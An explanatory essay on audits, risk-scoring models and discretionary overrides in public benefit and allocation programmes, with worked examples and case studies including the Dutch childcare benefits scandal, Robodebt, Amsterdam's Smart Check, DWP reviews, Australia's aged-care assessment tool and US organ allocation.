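Repeated audits increase the risk that an honest family loses its grant. *NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms* (2026), which studies digital rewards rather than welfare, gives an honest participant's chance of surviving T rounds of checks as (1 − aη)^T, where η is the false-positive rate. With monthly checks at the rates above, about 26% of honest families would lose their grant within two years.

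Several theoretical results depend on audits being accurate. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) finds that penalty rules designed for perfect checks fail when checks are noisy, because honest people sometimes get punished. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that their rule is still nearly optimal when errors are tiny, but they do not resolve the case of moderate errors. Dai and colleagues find that their audits still work when every claimant exploits a limited distortion equally, because the ranking stays the same. Random errors do more harm because they permanently exclude honest claimants.

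Requiring a second check before any penalty means far fewer honest families are punished. If the two checks make independent errors, the false-positive rate falls from 5% to 0.25%. The share of audited liars who are caught also falls, from 80% to 64%, so the agency has to audit 39% of claims instead of 31% to deter lying with the same penalty. Among 1,000 honest claims, it then makes about 390 first checks instead of 310 and wrongly punishes about one family instead of 16. The errors won't be independent if both officials rely on the same faulty record, so the second check should use different evidence.

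### What claimants believe

The formulas also assume that people know the audit rate and the penalty. With a true rate of 25% and a penalty of three times the gain, lying is not worthwhile. But someone who thinks the rate is 10% expects to gain 60% of B by lying. An honest applicant who has heard that officials often get things wrong may overestimate the risk of a penalty and not apply. Many applicants also don't know which errors count as lies, and a fine can't deter mistakes people don't know they are making. The town should publish its audit rate and penalties, give examples of what counts as a false claim, and let people correct a form without penalty before an audit begins.

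Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk assume that the agency can commit to its rules, which is hard for a public body with a tight budget. If audits deter almost all false claims, nearly every audit finds an honest household and looks like a waste of money. A manager who cuts audits will save money at first, but false claims will increase once applicants notice.

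## Choosing whom to investigate for fraud

Random audits fall mostly on honest people, so many agencies use software to pick out the claims that look most suspicious. Even a fairly accurate model can flag mostly correct claims, because correct claims are much more common than wrong ones. Suppose 500 of an agency's 10,000 claims are wrong, and its model flags 80% of the wrong claims and clears 90% of the correct ones. It would flag 400 wrong claims and 950 correct ones, so only about 30% of the flagged claims would be wrong.

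Statisticians call the share of wrong claims among all claims the base rate. If the base rate is p, the model flags a share s of wrong claims and a share f of correct ones, then the proportion of flagged claims that are wrong, or hit rate, is

h = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The same model has a hit rate of 67% when the base rate is 20%, but only 7.5% when the base rate is 1%. A model that did well in a trial on claims that staff already found suspicious can therefore do badly when an agency runs it on everybody.

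A hit rate of 30% is still useful, since 1,350 random checks would find only about 68 wrong claims. Whether the model does more good than harm depends largely on what happens to the about 950 people it flags whose claims are correct.

### Error and fraud

A claim can be wrong without being dishonest. If 150 of the 500 wrong claims are fraudulent, and the model flags 80% of those too, 120 of the 1,350 people it flags have committed fraud, or about one in eleven.

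The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sorts incorrect payments by cause. The table gives its estimates for 2025–26, from the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026).

| Category | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Claimant gave wrong information, and DWP suspects intent | £6.8 billion overpaid |
| Claimant error | Claimant gave wrong information without intent | £2.0 billion overpaid |
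| Official error | Officials made a mistake or acted late | £1.1 billion overpaid, £1.2 billion underpaid |
| Unfulfilled eligibility | Claimant got too little through their own error | £3.7 billion underpaid |

The fraud figure includes cases in which DWP suspects intent but has not proved it. The line between claimant error and official error is also open to dispute. The National Audit Office has objected for years that DWP blames some claimants for not properly declaring other benefits, even though DWP pays those benefits itself and has records of them.

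A model trained on claims labelled only as right or wrong cannot distinguish between the causes of a wrong claim. The staff who act on its flags have to determine the cause, and in the Netherlands they often assumed fraud.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who work or study can get between a third and 96% of the hourly cost of childcare from the state, depending on their income. The tax authority pays the benefit and polices it. By the best-known estimate, it wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud between 2005 and 2019 and demanded tens of thousands of euros from many of them. A redress scheme has since recognised many more victims.

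From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to choose some of the claims it checked. The model was trained on past claims that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. It gave each new claim a risk score, and an official manually checked the claims with the highest scores, without being told why they had scored highly. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

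But the model only selected claims for checking, and some of the worst cases did not start with a score. In 2013, after a gang had used Bulgarian migrants to collect benefits, politicians demanded tougher enforcement, and the authority set up a team to find childcare agencies that helped parents cheat. Officials had received tip-offs about one of the team's targets, an agency in Eindhoven. They visited sixteen of its childminders and found no evidence of fraud, but in April 2014 the authority classified 317 of the agency's clients as fraudsters. Almost all of them had dual nationality.

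The team often assumed an "80–20" split, in which four-fifths of the parents in such a group were frauds and one-fifth were innocent. It had no figures to support this. In the example with 10,000 claims, a model would have to clear 99% of correct claims, not 90%, for four-fifths of the people it flagged to have made any mistake, fraudulent or not. Of the parents it had labelled as fraudsters, the authority referred only about 200 for prosecution, and these cases led to 15 convictions and eight settlements. A failure to prosecute doesn't prove that a claim was correct, but those numbers are far below 80%.

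The authority reclaimed the entire benefit from another 8,000 or so parents over small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unreported change in income. For example, a family whose childcare cost €10,000 a year might receive €9,000 from the state and have to pay the other €1,000 itself. If the family paid only €800, the authority would demand all €9,000 back. If the authority had instead covered 90% of the €9,800 actually paid, it would have asked for €180.

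The benefits law of 2005 had no hardship clause, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld full repayment for years. In October 2019 it reversed itself and ruled that the authority could consider what was proportionate in each case. Parents whom officials had labelled as deliberate or grossly negligent also lost the usual arrangement, under which people pay what they can for two years and the state stops collecting the rest.

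Removing nationality from the model would have spared some foreign parents an unfair check, but it would not have helped a parent who had forgotten a signature and whom officials checked for another reason. A proportionate repayment rule would have limited the damage from every mistaken flag, whether it came from the model, a tip-off or an official's prejudice.

A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. Six years later, officials have completed nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases, according to the government's letter to parliament in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), but many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses.

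The government wants to make an offer to everyone entitled to this extra compensation by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling most of the cases completes about 300 a month and needs to complete at least 675. Parents can get an offer in as little as a month if they list their own losses on a government website. Four in five choose the foundation instead, which takes about three times as long but lets them tell their story to someone. The minister in charge, Sandra Palmen, was a lawyer at the tax authority who warned her superiors in 2017 that the authority was acting wrongly. Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) reports that a bill sent to parliament in October would set clearer steps and deadlines for parents and councils.

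The state's liability may also be growing. In a case brought by the children of one affected parent, a court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm the children had suffered. The court published its ruling on 25 November 2026, and three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, have questioned the government about it in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

### Robodebt and the average fortnight

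Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar damage without a learned model. From 2015 to 2019, the government looked for overpaid benefits by comparing the income people had reported each fortnight with the yearly income on their tax records. Where it lacked fortnightly figures, it divided the yearly total by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. A woman works for the first half of the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight, and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives A$500 for each of the remaining 13 fortnights.

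1. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.
2. At that income, her benefit would fall by half of A$900, leaving A$50.
3. The scheme concludes that the government overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights.
4. She receives a demand for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

The calculation is right only for people whose earnings barely change, and people on unemployment benefit are especially likely to have had irregular work. The mismatch was a reasonable prompt for an inquiry, which is how staff used it before Robodebt, when they could ask employers for the missing details. Under the new scheme, the government asked the claimant to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If the claimant couldn't do so or never saw the letter, the government could treat the average as proof of the debt. The law required the government to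 establish that a debt existed, so in practice the scheme reversed the burden of proof.

A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in July 2023 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law, and that the proposal put to Cabinet did not mention that new legislation was needed. It also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

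A claimant could have checked the arithmetic on a calculator, but that was little help to somebody who no longer had the payslips. Publishing the formula also would not have made it lawful.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to avoid such failures. City staff screen welfare applications and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, call applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city wanted a model, Smart Check, that would send fewer people to investigators while finding a higher share of applications that deserved rejection. It also wanted the model to be less biased than its staff. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the project using code and documents from the city and results the city calculated for the journalists.

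Smart Check used 15 inputs. *Researchworthiness*, the city's description in the Algorithm Register, lists information on housing, income, assets and past benefits. None of the inputs recorded nationality, gender or ethnic background, though some could act as proxies for them. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so staff can see how much each input contributed to a score. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

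The training data came from past investigations, and it had two weaknesses. Staff had disagreed about what made an application "investigation-worthy". And more than half of the training cases carried that label, whereas staff had flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process. If half the training cases deserve investigation but only 7% of real ones do, and they otherwise look alike, the odds at the threshold are

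(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.10

so an application that barely crosses the threshold has about a 9% chance of deserving investigation, not 56%.

The city had several ways to test for bias. The table shows how they came out for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
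| Share of the whole group who were wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate who were wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the false discovery rate, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. By every other measure it was harder on foreigners. The measures are linked by an identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × s

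where FPR is the false positive rate, FDR is the false discovery rate, and p and s are, as before, the base rate and the share of those cases that the model catches. The figures in the table imply that p was 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. Even if the model had had the same FDR and the same s for both groups, its false positive rate would have been about 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports goes further and argues that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The identity doesn't show that, because a better model can narrow several gaps at once. It shows that an imperfect model can't close all of them while the base rates differ. The base rates themselves came from staff judgements, which may have been biased.

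Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because unnecessary investigations hurt people, and the city wanted each group to bear the same amount of that harm. It tested the first model on recent applications, without consequences for anyone, and found that non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western ones.

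The city then reweighted the training data. Suppose 24 of 60 Western applicants carry the "investigation-worthy" label, and 26 of 40 non-Western applicants do. One standard method counts each labelled Western applicant as 1.25 people and each labelled non-Western applicant as 0.77, and adjusts the unlabelled applicants in the opposite direction. The labelled share of each group is then 50%, so the model is less likely to rely on an input merely because it is associated with nationality. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions. In the next test, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished, but a gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

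In mid-2023 the city let the new version screen all incoming applications. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Investigations mostly increased, and investigators were barely more likely than before to find something wrong. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations and would have been easy to fix. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The weights may have overcorrected for applicants who differed from those in the training data, and some of the difference could have been chance, since the data covered only a few months.

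The city announced in late November 2023 that it was shelving the project. According to Lighthouse Reports, it did so because the model had neither removed bias nor improved on the old process. The Algorithm Register entry lists the model as out of use since September 2023 without giving a reason, and still describes it as fairer and more accurate than staff, which was a reasonable summary of the tests before the pilot. The entry also stresses that the model only advised: one employee checked each flag, another investigated, and a third made the decision. These steps protect people from a wrongful refusal, but an honest applicant may still be investigated.

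The pilot was also harder to learn from because the model screened every application, leaving the city with no current results from staff for comparison. The city could have sent a random half of the applications to the old process. Even so, Amsterdam found the problem within months because it had decided beforehand what to measure. Rotterdam, which had built a similar model, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code designed to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

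### Models and random checks in Britain

Since 2022, DWP has been reviewing claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, in a programme called Targeted Case Review. It is now testing a model to help choose which claims to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that staff will make all the decisions and that researchers worry about unfairness to some claimants.

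A month earlier, in the parliamentary exchange *Social Security Benefits* (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026), an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and how the results differed between groups. The minister replied that DWP does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. That answer is consistent with the test, since a case review officially checks whether a claim is accurate. But a claimant who has to produce documents to keep their income may not see much difference between a review and a fraud investigation.

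The results of earlier reviews show why the test needs a random comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives these figures:

| Year | Reviews | Claims found incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 32% |
| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 24% |
| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 20% |

In the last of those years, DWP also examined a random sample of claims for its official statistics and found 24% of them incorrect, a higher rate than the targeted reviews found. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) gives DWP's explanation that the random exercise counts any mistake of 10p or more, while the reviews look for larger ones. That may well be true, but it means that neither figure shows how good the targeting is. To measure that, DWP would have to give a random group of claimants the same review,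 under the same rules, as the group its model selects.

Since 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to flag risky requests for Universal Credit advances, the loans that new claimants can get while they wait for their first payment. DWP mixes the flagged requests with a random control group, and the staff who review them do not know which is which. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that the model was about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the legal campaign group Foxglove, describes a similar arrangement. Foxglove had suspected that a DWP algorithm was unfairly targeting disabled people. After three years it found that caseworkers received a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases without seeing the scores, and it dropped its legal case.

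The advances model has saved little money. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected.

DWP's fairness results for this model depend on the measure, as Amsterdam's did. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff rejected about the same share of flagged requests from each group, so a flag was about equally reliable for both. But if it flagged 4% of one group and 2% of the other, and half the flags in each were wrong, 2% of the first group would face a needless check, against 1% of the second. Claimants aged 45 and over fared worse on both measures than those aged 35 to 44. They were more likely to be flagged, and the flags on them were less often right. DWP said it would retrain the model. It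 lacked the data to test any other characteristic that equality law protects, including race and disability.

A random group costs surprisingly little. Return to the agency with 10,000 claims and suppose it can make 1,350 checks.

| How the agency chooses | Wrong claims found | Correct claims checked |
|---|---|---|
| All from the model's flags | 400 | 950 |
| 90% from the flags, 10% at random | 367 | 983 |
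| All at random | 68 | 1,282 |

Reserving a tenth of the checks for random selection loses about 33 of the 400 wrong claims. But random checks can find kinds of error that the model misses, and they ease the selective labels problem when the agency retrains it. They also give everyone some chance of an audit, so a fraudster can't rely on looking low-risk. One batch of 135 checks is too small to measure the base rate well, since a true rate of 5% could easily come out as 2% or 8%, but pooling the results over a year gives a better estimate.

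### When recovered money is the target

DWP judges its fraud and error work mainly by how much money it saves. It aims to save £13.6 billion through Targeted Case Review by March 2030. This total includes past overpayments that reviewers detect and an estimate of future ones they prevent. DWP calculates the estimate by multiplying the correction to a claim by how long the error would probably have lasted. In 2024–25, savings came to £901 million, or about £975 per review.

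As DWP describes it, this measure does not count money that the state owes to claimants. Reviewers do find underpaid claims, and the number of "incorrect" claims includes them, but correcting one adds nothing to savings. This matters most for disabled people. In 2025–26 DWP overpaid an estimated 2.3% of spending on Personal Independence Payment, a benefit for people with long-term illnesses or disabilities. Claimants missed out on an amount equal to 3.3% of spending because they had not reported that they needed more help or that their condition had worsened. DWP publishes figures for this unfulfilled eligibility separately from its main fraud and error statistics. A reviewer with a savings target has good reason to look for overpayments but little reason to look for unfulfilled eligibility.

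The target also affects how many people an agency flags. A fuller measure of a review programme's value would be

W = O + U − cN − hF

where O is the overpayments it stops, U is the underpayments it corrects, N is the number of reviews, c is the cost of each, F is the number of people with correct claims whom it reviews, and h is the burden on each of them. A target for recovered money counts only O.

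Suppose that, of the 400 wrong claims the model flags in the example, 240 are overpaid and 160 are underpaid, each by £1,000. A review costs the agency £100, and the worry and paperwork are as bad for an honest claimant as losing £150. The agency considers lowering the threshold so that the model catches 450 wrong claims but also flags 2,050 correct ones.

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
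|---|---|---|
| Overpayments stopped (O) | £240,000 | £270,000 |
| Underpayments corrected (U) | £160,000 | £180,000 |
| Cost of reviews (cN) | £135,000 | £250,000 |
| Burden on people with correct claims (hF) | £142,500 | £307,500 |
| Overall value (W) | £122,500 | −£107,500 |

Lowering the threshold recovers another £30,000, so a manager with a savings target would do it, even though the programme would then do more harm than good.

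The measure is more seriously wrong if the agency stops payments to people who fail to respond and counts the money as saved. At the original threshold, the agency reviews 950 people with correct claims. If a tenth of them are too ill, frightened or disorganised to send their documents, and each loses £6,000 a year, the agency records another £570,000 in savings. That is more than twice what it saves by stopping real overpayments, and all of it comes from exclusion errors, in which people lose money they were entitled to. A model trained to predict savings would also learn to select people who struggle with paperwork.

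The burden h can be far higher than £150. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) describes a 64-year-old claimant in Bristol whom DWP has reviewed repeatedly since August 2024. According to the report, DWP knew of her history of suicidal thoughts, and the distress led her to attempt suicide during this period. The first review ended with a demand for nearly £2,000, and a complaints body found that DWP had given her wrong advice about her service charges. DWP began the next review less than three months later, although it is supposed to wait six. In November 2026, after starting another review, it apologised and told her there would be no more. Nothing in her case suggests that a model selected her, and one case doesn't show how common such harm is. The savings figures don't show this either, because they leave out harm to claimants.

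An agency can correct much of this by changing what it reports. Alongside the money it recovers, it should publish how much it pays to people it finds were underpaid, how many people with correct claims it reviews, and how many payments it stops and later restores. DWP already records underpaid claims among the 243,600 incorrect claims its reviews had found by March 2025, so it could begin by publishing the underpaid claims separately.

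## Overrides, exceptions and appeals

Any score will be wrong for some people, so most programmes allow somebody to depart from it. A caseworker may override the result, replacing it in a particular case. A doctor may request an exception for a patient whose illness doesn't fit the rules, or an applicant may appeal against a refusal. All of these can correct mistakes, but when the good is scarce they also take it from somebody else, who usually never hears about it.

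Suppose a household in the town scores 55 because its file doesn't mention a child's cancer treatment, and its true need is 75. A caseworker moves it above the cut-off, and a household with a need of 61 loses its flat. The override gains 14 points of need. If the caseworker was misled and the household's need really is 55, the override loses 6 points. Overrides like these help on average if caseworkers are right more than 30% of the time. If the mistaken ones go to households with a need of 40, that threshold rises to 60%.

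Staff can be good at correcting wrong scores. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County ignored many of the wrong scores that a software fault had produced. But anyone who can correct a score can also change it as a favour. Australia has recently taken almost all such discretion away from the people who assess older citizens for home care. In American organ allocation, discretion grew until one organ in five went to somebody out of turn.

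### How Australia sets a home-care class

Since November 2025, assessors have had to record an older person's answers in software called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An algorithm then places the person in a basic home-support programme, in a numbered funding level of a larger programme called Support at Home, or in neither. A separate algorithm rates how urgently people in Support at Home need their funding.

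Internal papers that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe three layers in the funding algorithm. The first covers what the person can do unaided, the second how well their existing help covers what they can't do, and the third "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than others like it. In a hypothetical case, two women both need help with washing and dressing, but only one has a daughter who comes every morning to help. The first layer treats the women the same, and the second distinguishes between them because of the daughter's help. If the woman without that help also has a condition that complicates her care, the third layer may separate them further.

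An official called an assessment delegate formally makes the decision, but has no choice about the result. The Aged Care Act requires delegates to follow the criteria in the Aged Care Rules, and section 81-10 of the Rules sets out the criteria for each class. The department interprets this to mean that delegates can't choose a class for ongoing home support other than the one the algorithm produces. An assessor who thinks a person classified at level 3 should be at level 4 can't change the level.

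The software still has an override function, which prompts assessors for a reason. They may use it to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. The department told assessment organisations that it would monitor use of the function and raise any misuse with them under their contracts. The department allowed no wider exception for First Nations people, though it suggested that assessors consider culturally appropriate tests.

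According to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, earlier guidance promised assessors a real override, but the department removed it before the launch. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* quotes Lynda Henderson, one of the tool's designers, on her "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

### What the trial tested

The department's main evidence for the algorithm is a 2023 trial that collected 22,002 assessments. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data, and its report is among the released papers. Taylor Fry mostly assessed whether the data were good enough to build a system that would work alongside human funding decisions. Its remit did not include whether the system would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker. It also thought it would be prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it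 affect anyone's funding, and urged the department to validate the data further.

The trial collected little data on some conditions. Assessors used the incontinence and depression questionnaires in under 3% of assessments, or for fewer than about 660 people each. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for them. But there is less data for fitting a formula when a problem is rare, and an assessor's judgement would be most useful for people with rare combinations of problems.

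An article in Aged Care Insite criticises the IAT more broadly for combining 11 separate validated tests whose errors compound. If each test were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people. That figure overstates the risk, because assessors use only the tests a person needs and one wrong answer may not change the person's class. The article's stronger criticism is that no studies have examined how well these assessments predict the services people go on to use or how they fare, so nobody can say how good the algorithm is.

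### Complaints and reviews

People who disagree with their class have 28 days to ask the department for a review. Liao reports 989 requests in the roughly seven months since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25, so the monthly rate rose about tenfold. HelloCare (2026) reports that the Older Persons Advocacy Network, a charity, handled about 7,500 requests for information and advocacy on home support in the first three months, up by half on the previous quarter. The new law and the new programme that started at the same time probably caused some of both increases, and not all of the charity's requests concerned the algorithm.

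By early June 2026 the department had closed 606 of the reviews. It upheld the original decision in 92 cases and changed or cancelled it in 132, which is 59% of the cases it decided on the merits. Applicants withdrew 215, and another 102 had no legal standing. The remaining 65 closed cases are unexplained.

People with obvious mistakes in their assessments are the most likely to complain, so the 59% figure can't be applied to all classes. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If the pace stayed similar, fewer than 1% of the people assessed asked for a review. The rest may have been content, or too ill or tired to write a letter within 28 days.

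Reviewers also seem to have limited powers. If section 81-10 binds the delegate, it presumably binds whoever reviews the delegate's decision. A reviewer could then correct a wrong answer on the form, but could not decide that the algorithm had given a correct answer too little weight.

The department has since added an escalation pathway for complex cases. According to Liao, assessors can change the system's inputs, but the algorithm still determines the funding. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that assessors will be able to reopen and amend a finished assessment.

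This is useful when an answer was wrong. When the answers were right but the result looks wrong, it gives a conscientious assessor a reason to change the answers until the algorithm assigns the class the assessor thinks is right. The department would then have a false record of the person's condition, with no sign that the assessor had disagreed with the algorithm, and would use such records to update the algorithm. There is no evidence in the published figures that assessors do this, but it would be hard to detect because these edits look the same as corrections.

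### Consistency and limited money

The department argues that the result should be fixed because people with similar needs should get the same funding, and funding is limited. If assessors could change the class, two people in the same condition might get different amounts because one had a more generous assessor.

The argument has some force. Suppose assessors working alone choose the right level half the time and are otherwise one level too high or too low. An algorithm gets 90% of people exactly right but puts the other 10% two levels too low, because it misses something about their condition. The algorithm is better on average, but its errors always fall on the same kind of person, and reassessing them with the same algorithm won't help.

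A limited override could improve on both. For example, an assessor could be allowed to replace the algorithm's level with their own only if the two differ by at least two levels.

| Who decides | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|
| Assessor alone | 0.5 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.2 |
| Algorithm, with overrides for gaps of two or more | 0.075 |
| The same, if assessors judge everybody one level too high | 0.55 |

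Under the limited override, assessors never change a correct result, and they catch three-quarters of the bad ones. The last row shows the case the department fears, in which assessors feel sorry for their clients and consistently aim one level higher. The same rule then does worse than the algorithm alone and costs more. A real department can find out which row applies only by letting some assessors override the algorithm and then having someone else reassess a sample of their clients.

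Limited money is a reason to cap the total cost of overrides, which a department could do by reserving a small part of its budget for them. It is a weaker reason to forbid overrides, because the department also misspends money under the current rule whenever the algorithm ranks someone too high.

### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, published a report on the IAT on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors could not change results they thought clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not followed two recommendations from the Royal Commission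 into Robodebt, the unlawful debt-collection scheme. One was for plain-language explanations, published rules and algorithms, and a route to review. The other was for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

The Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, in an internal email from October 2025, an official had written that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. The official also noted that the Rules spell out the first two layers but not the equations behind the third. Both descriptions are fair, because the method is simple enough for an expert to check but the public didn't have all of it. The department published more about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outside experts could use this to reproduce people's results.

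The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or how often they were wrong. It is therefore good evidence that the process is unfair to people who get a wrong result, but it gives no estimate of their number. The department pointed to its 2023 trial and to the more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

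The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The best-interests ground is too loose for a programme with a fixed budget, since more help is in almost everybody's best interests. Liao describes an opposition bill in the Senate that would restore assessors' power to depart from the algorithm on clinical grounds. Decision letters would have to explain the tool's part in the outcome, and people assessed since the launch could ask for a fresh assessment if they thought they were in the wrong class.

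The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process. A Senate committee issued an interim report in November 2026, and the government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of 2027. The January route can help people whose answers were right only if its reviewers can depart from the formula.

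### Organs out of sequence

When somebody in the United States donates an organ, a computer lists the matching patients in order of priority. A local non-profit called an organ procurement organisation then offers the organ to each patient's hospital in turn. It can also skip patients and offer the organ to someone further down the list, which is known as allocation out of sequence. The share of kidneys allocated this way rose from 2% in 2020 to 18% in 2023. The share for all organs was 20% in 2024.

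Procurement organisations defend the practice as a way to avoid waste. A kidney deteriorates once it leaves the donor, and each refusal takes time. After dozens of refusals, an organisation may do better to call a hospital it knows will accept a difficult kidney.

Let w be the chance that nobody uses the kidney if the organisation keeps to the list, and w′ the chance if it skips. Let V be the benefit to the patient who would get the kidney in sequence, and V′ the benefit to the patient who gets it by skipping. Skipping does more good on average when

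(1 − w′)V′ > (1 − w)V

If w is 60% and w′ is 10%, skipping is worthwhile if the second patient gains at least 44% as much as the first. If w is 15%, the second patient has to gain at least 94% as much. The defence is therefore strong for a kidney that many hospitals have turned down, but weak for a good kidney that somebody near the top of the list would soon have taken.

As skipping spread, the share of recovered kidneys that nobody used rose from about a fifth to more than a quarter, whereas one might expect it to fall if skipping were rescuing large numbers of kidneys. This isn't conclusive, because the supply of kidneys was also changing and waste might have risen further without skipping. But it puts the burden on the organisations to prove that skipping rescues kidneys. They also have an interest in the matter, because federal rules grade them on how many donors they find and how many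 organs are transplanted, and skipping a patient does not lower their grade.

Skipping may cause some of the delay it is meant to reduce. A hospital that expects quick out-of-sequence offers has less reason to accept a doubtful kidney when its patient's turn comes.

Under federal scrutiny, the overall rate of skipping fell to 9% by early 2026. So at least half of the skipping was avoidable, though it might still have been useful. Comparing kidneys of similar quality and similar time outside the body from before and after the fall would show whether it was. If the later ones went to waste no more often, the skipped patients lost their turn without any reduction in waste.

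### Hearts first, questions later

American heart transplant doctors have a more formal way to bypass the order. If a patient doesn't meet the criteria for an urgency tier, the hospital can request that tier as an exception. The patient gets the higher priority at once, and a board of doctors from other hospitals reviews the request afterwards. Over a quarter of these patients had their transplant before the request reached the reviewers.

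A review at that point can't change who got the heart. The tenancy example in the discussion of audits had a milder version of this problem, because the town eventually evicted a household that lied, though only after six months, whereas a heart patient keeps the heart. Even if the boards rejected every weak request that reached them in time, a hospital that filed a weak request would still have roughly a one-in-four chance of success, assuming that weak requests move as fast as strong ones.

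Some of these patients could die within days, which is the reason for acting first, but that urgency justifies a fast review more than no review. A single on-call doctor from another region could approve or refuse a request within a few hours, and the full board could examine it later. The on-call doctor would make more mistakes than a board, but would see the request in time for a refusal to matter.

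British liver doctors who think the rules treat a patient unfairly must first appeal to a national panel of clinicians from the transplant centres, and the patient gains nothing until the panel agrees. Requiring approval first is easier for livers because the super-urgent list already covers the patients who can't wait, and most others can wait a few days for an answer. Panel members have a reason to be strict that the procurement organisations lack, because their own patients are waiting for the same livers. Having patients on the list could also tempt members to approve one another's requests, so an agency with such a panel should check whether members whose own requests succeed more often also vote yes more often.

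### What a South African court required

An appeals process has to be able to correct the mistake that led to the appeal. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which began during the pandemic, pays a few hundred rand a month to adults with almost no income. The government accepted applications only online. It checked applicants against official databases and bank records, and refused those whose accounts had received more than a set limit, which was R624 a month at the time of the court case.

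Suppose a woman's brother sends her R700 to buy medicine for their mother. The check counts it as her income and refuses her. She appeals, but the rules don't let her submit new evidence, so the appeal body looks at the same bank record and reaches the same answer. The software's arithmetic is correct, so repeating the calculation can't reveal that the money should not have counted as her income.

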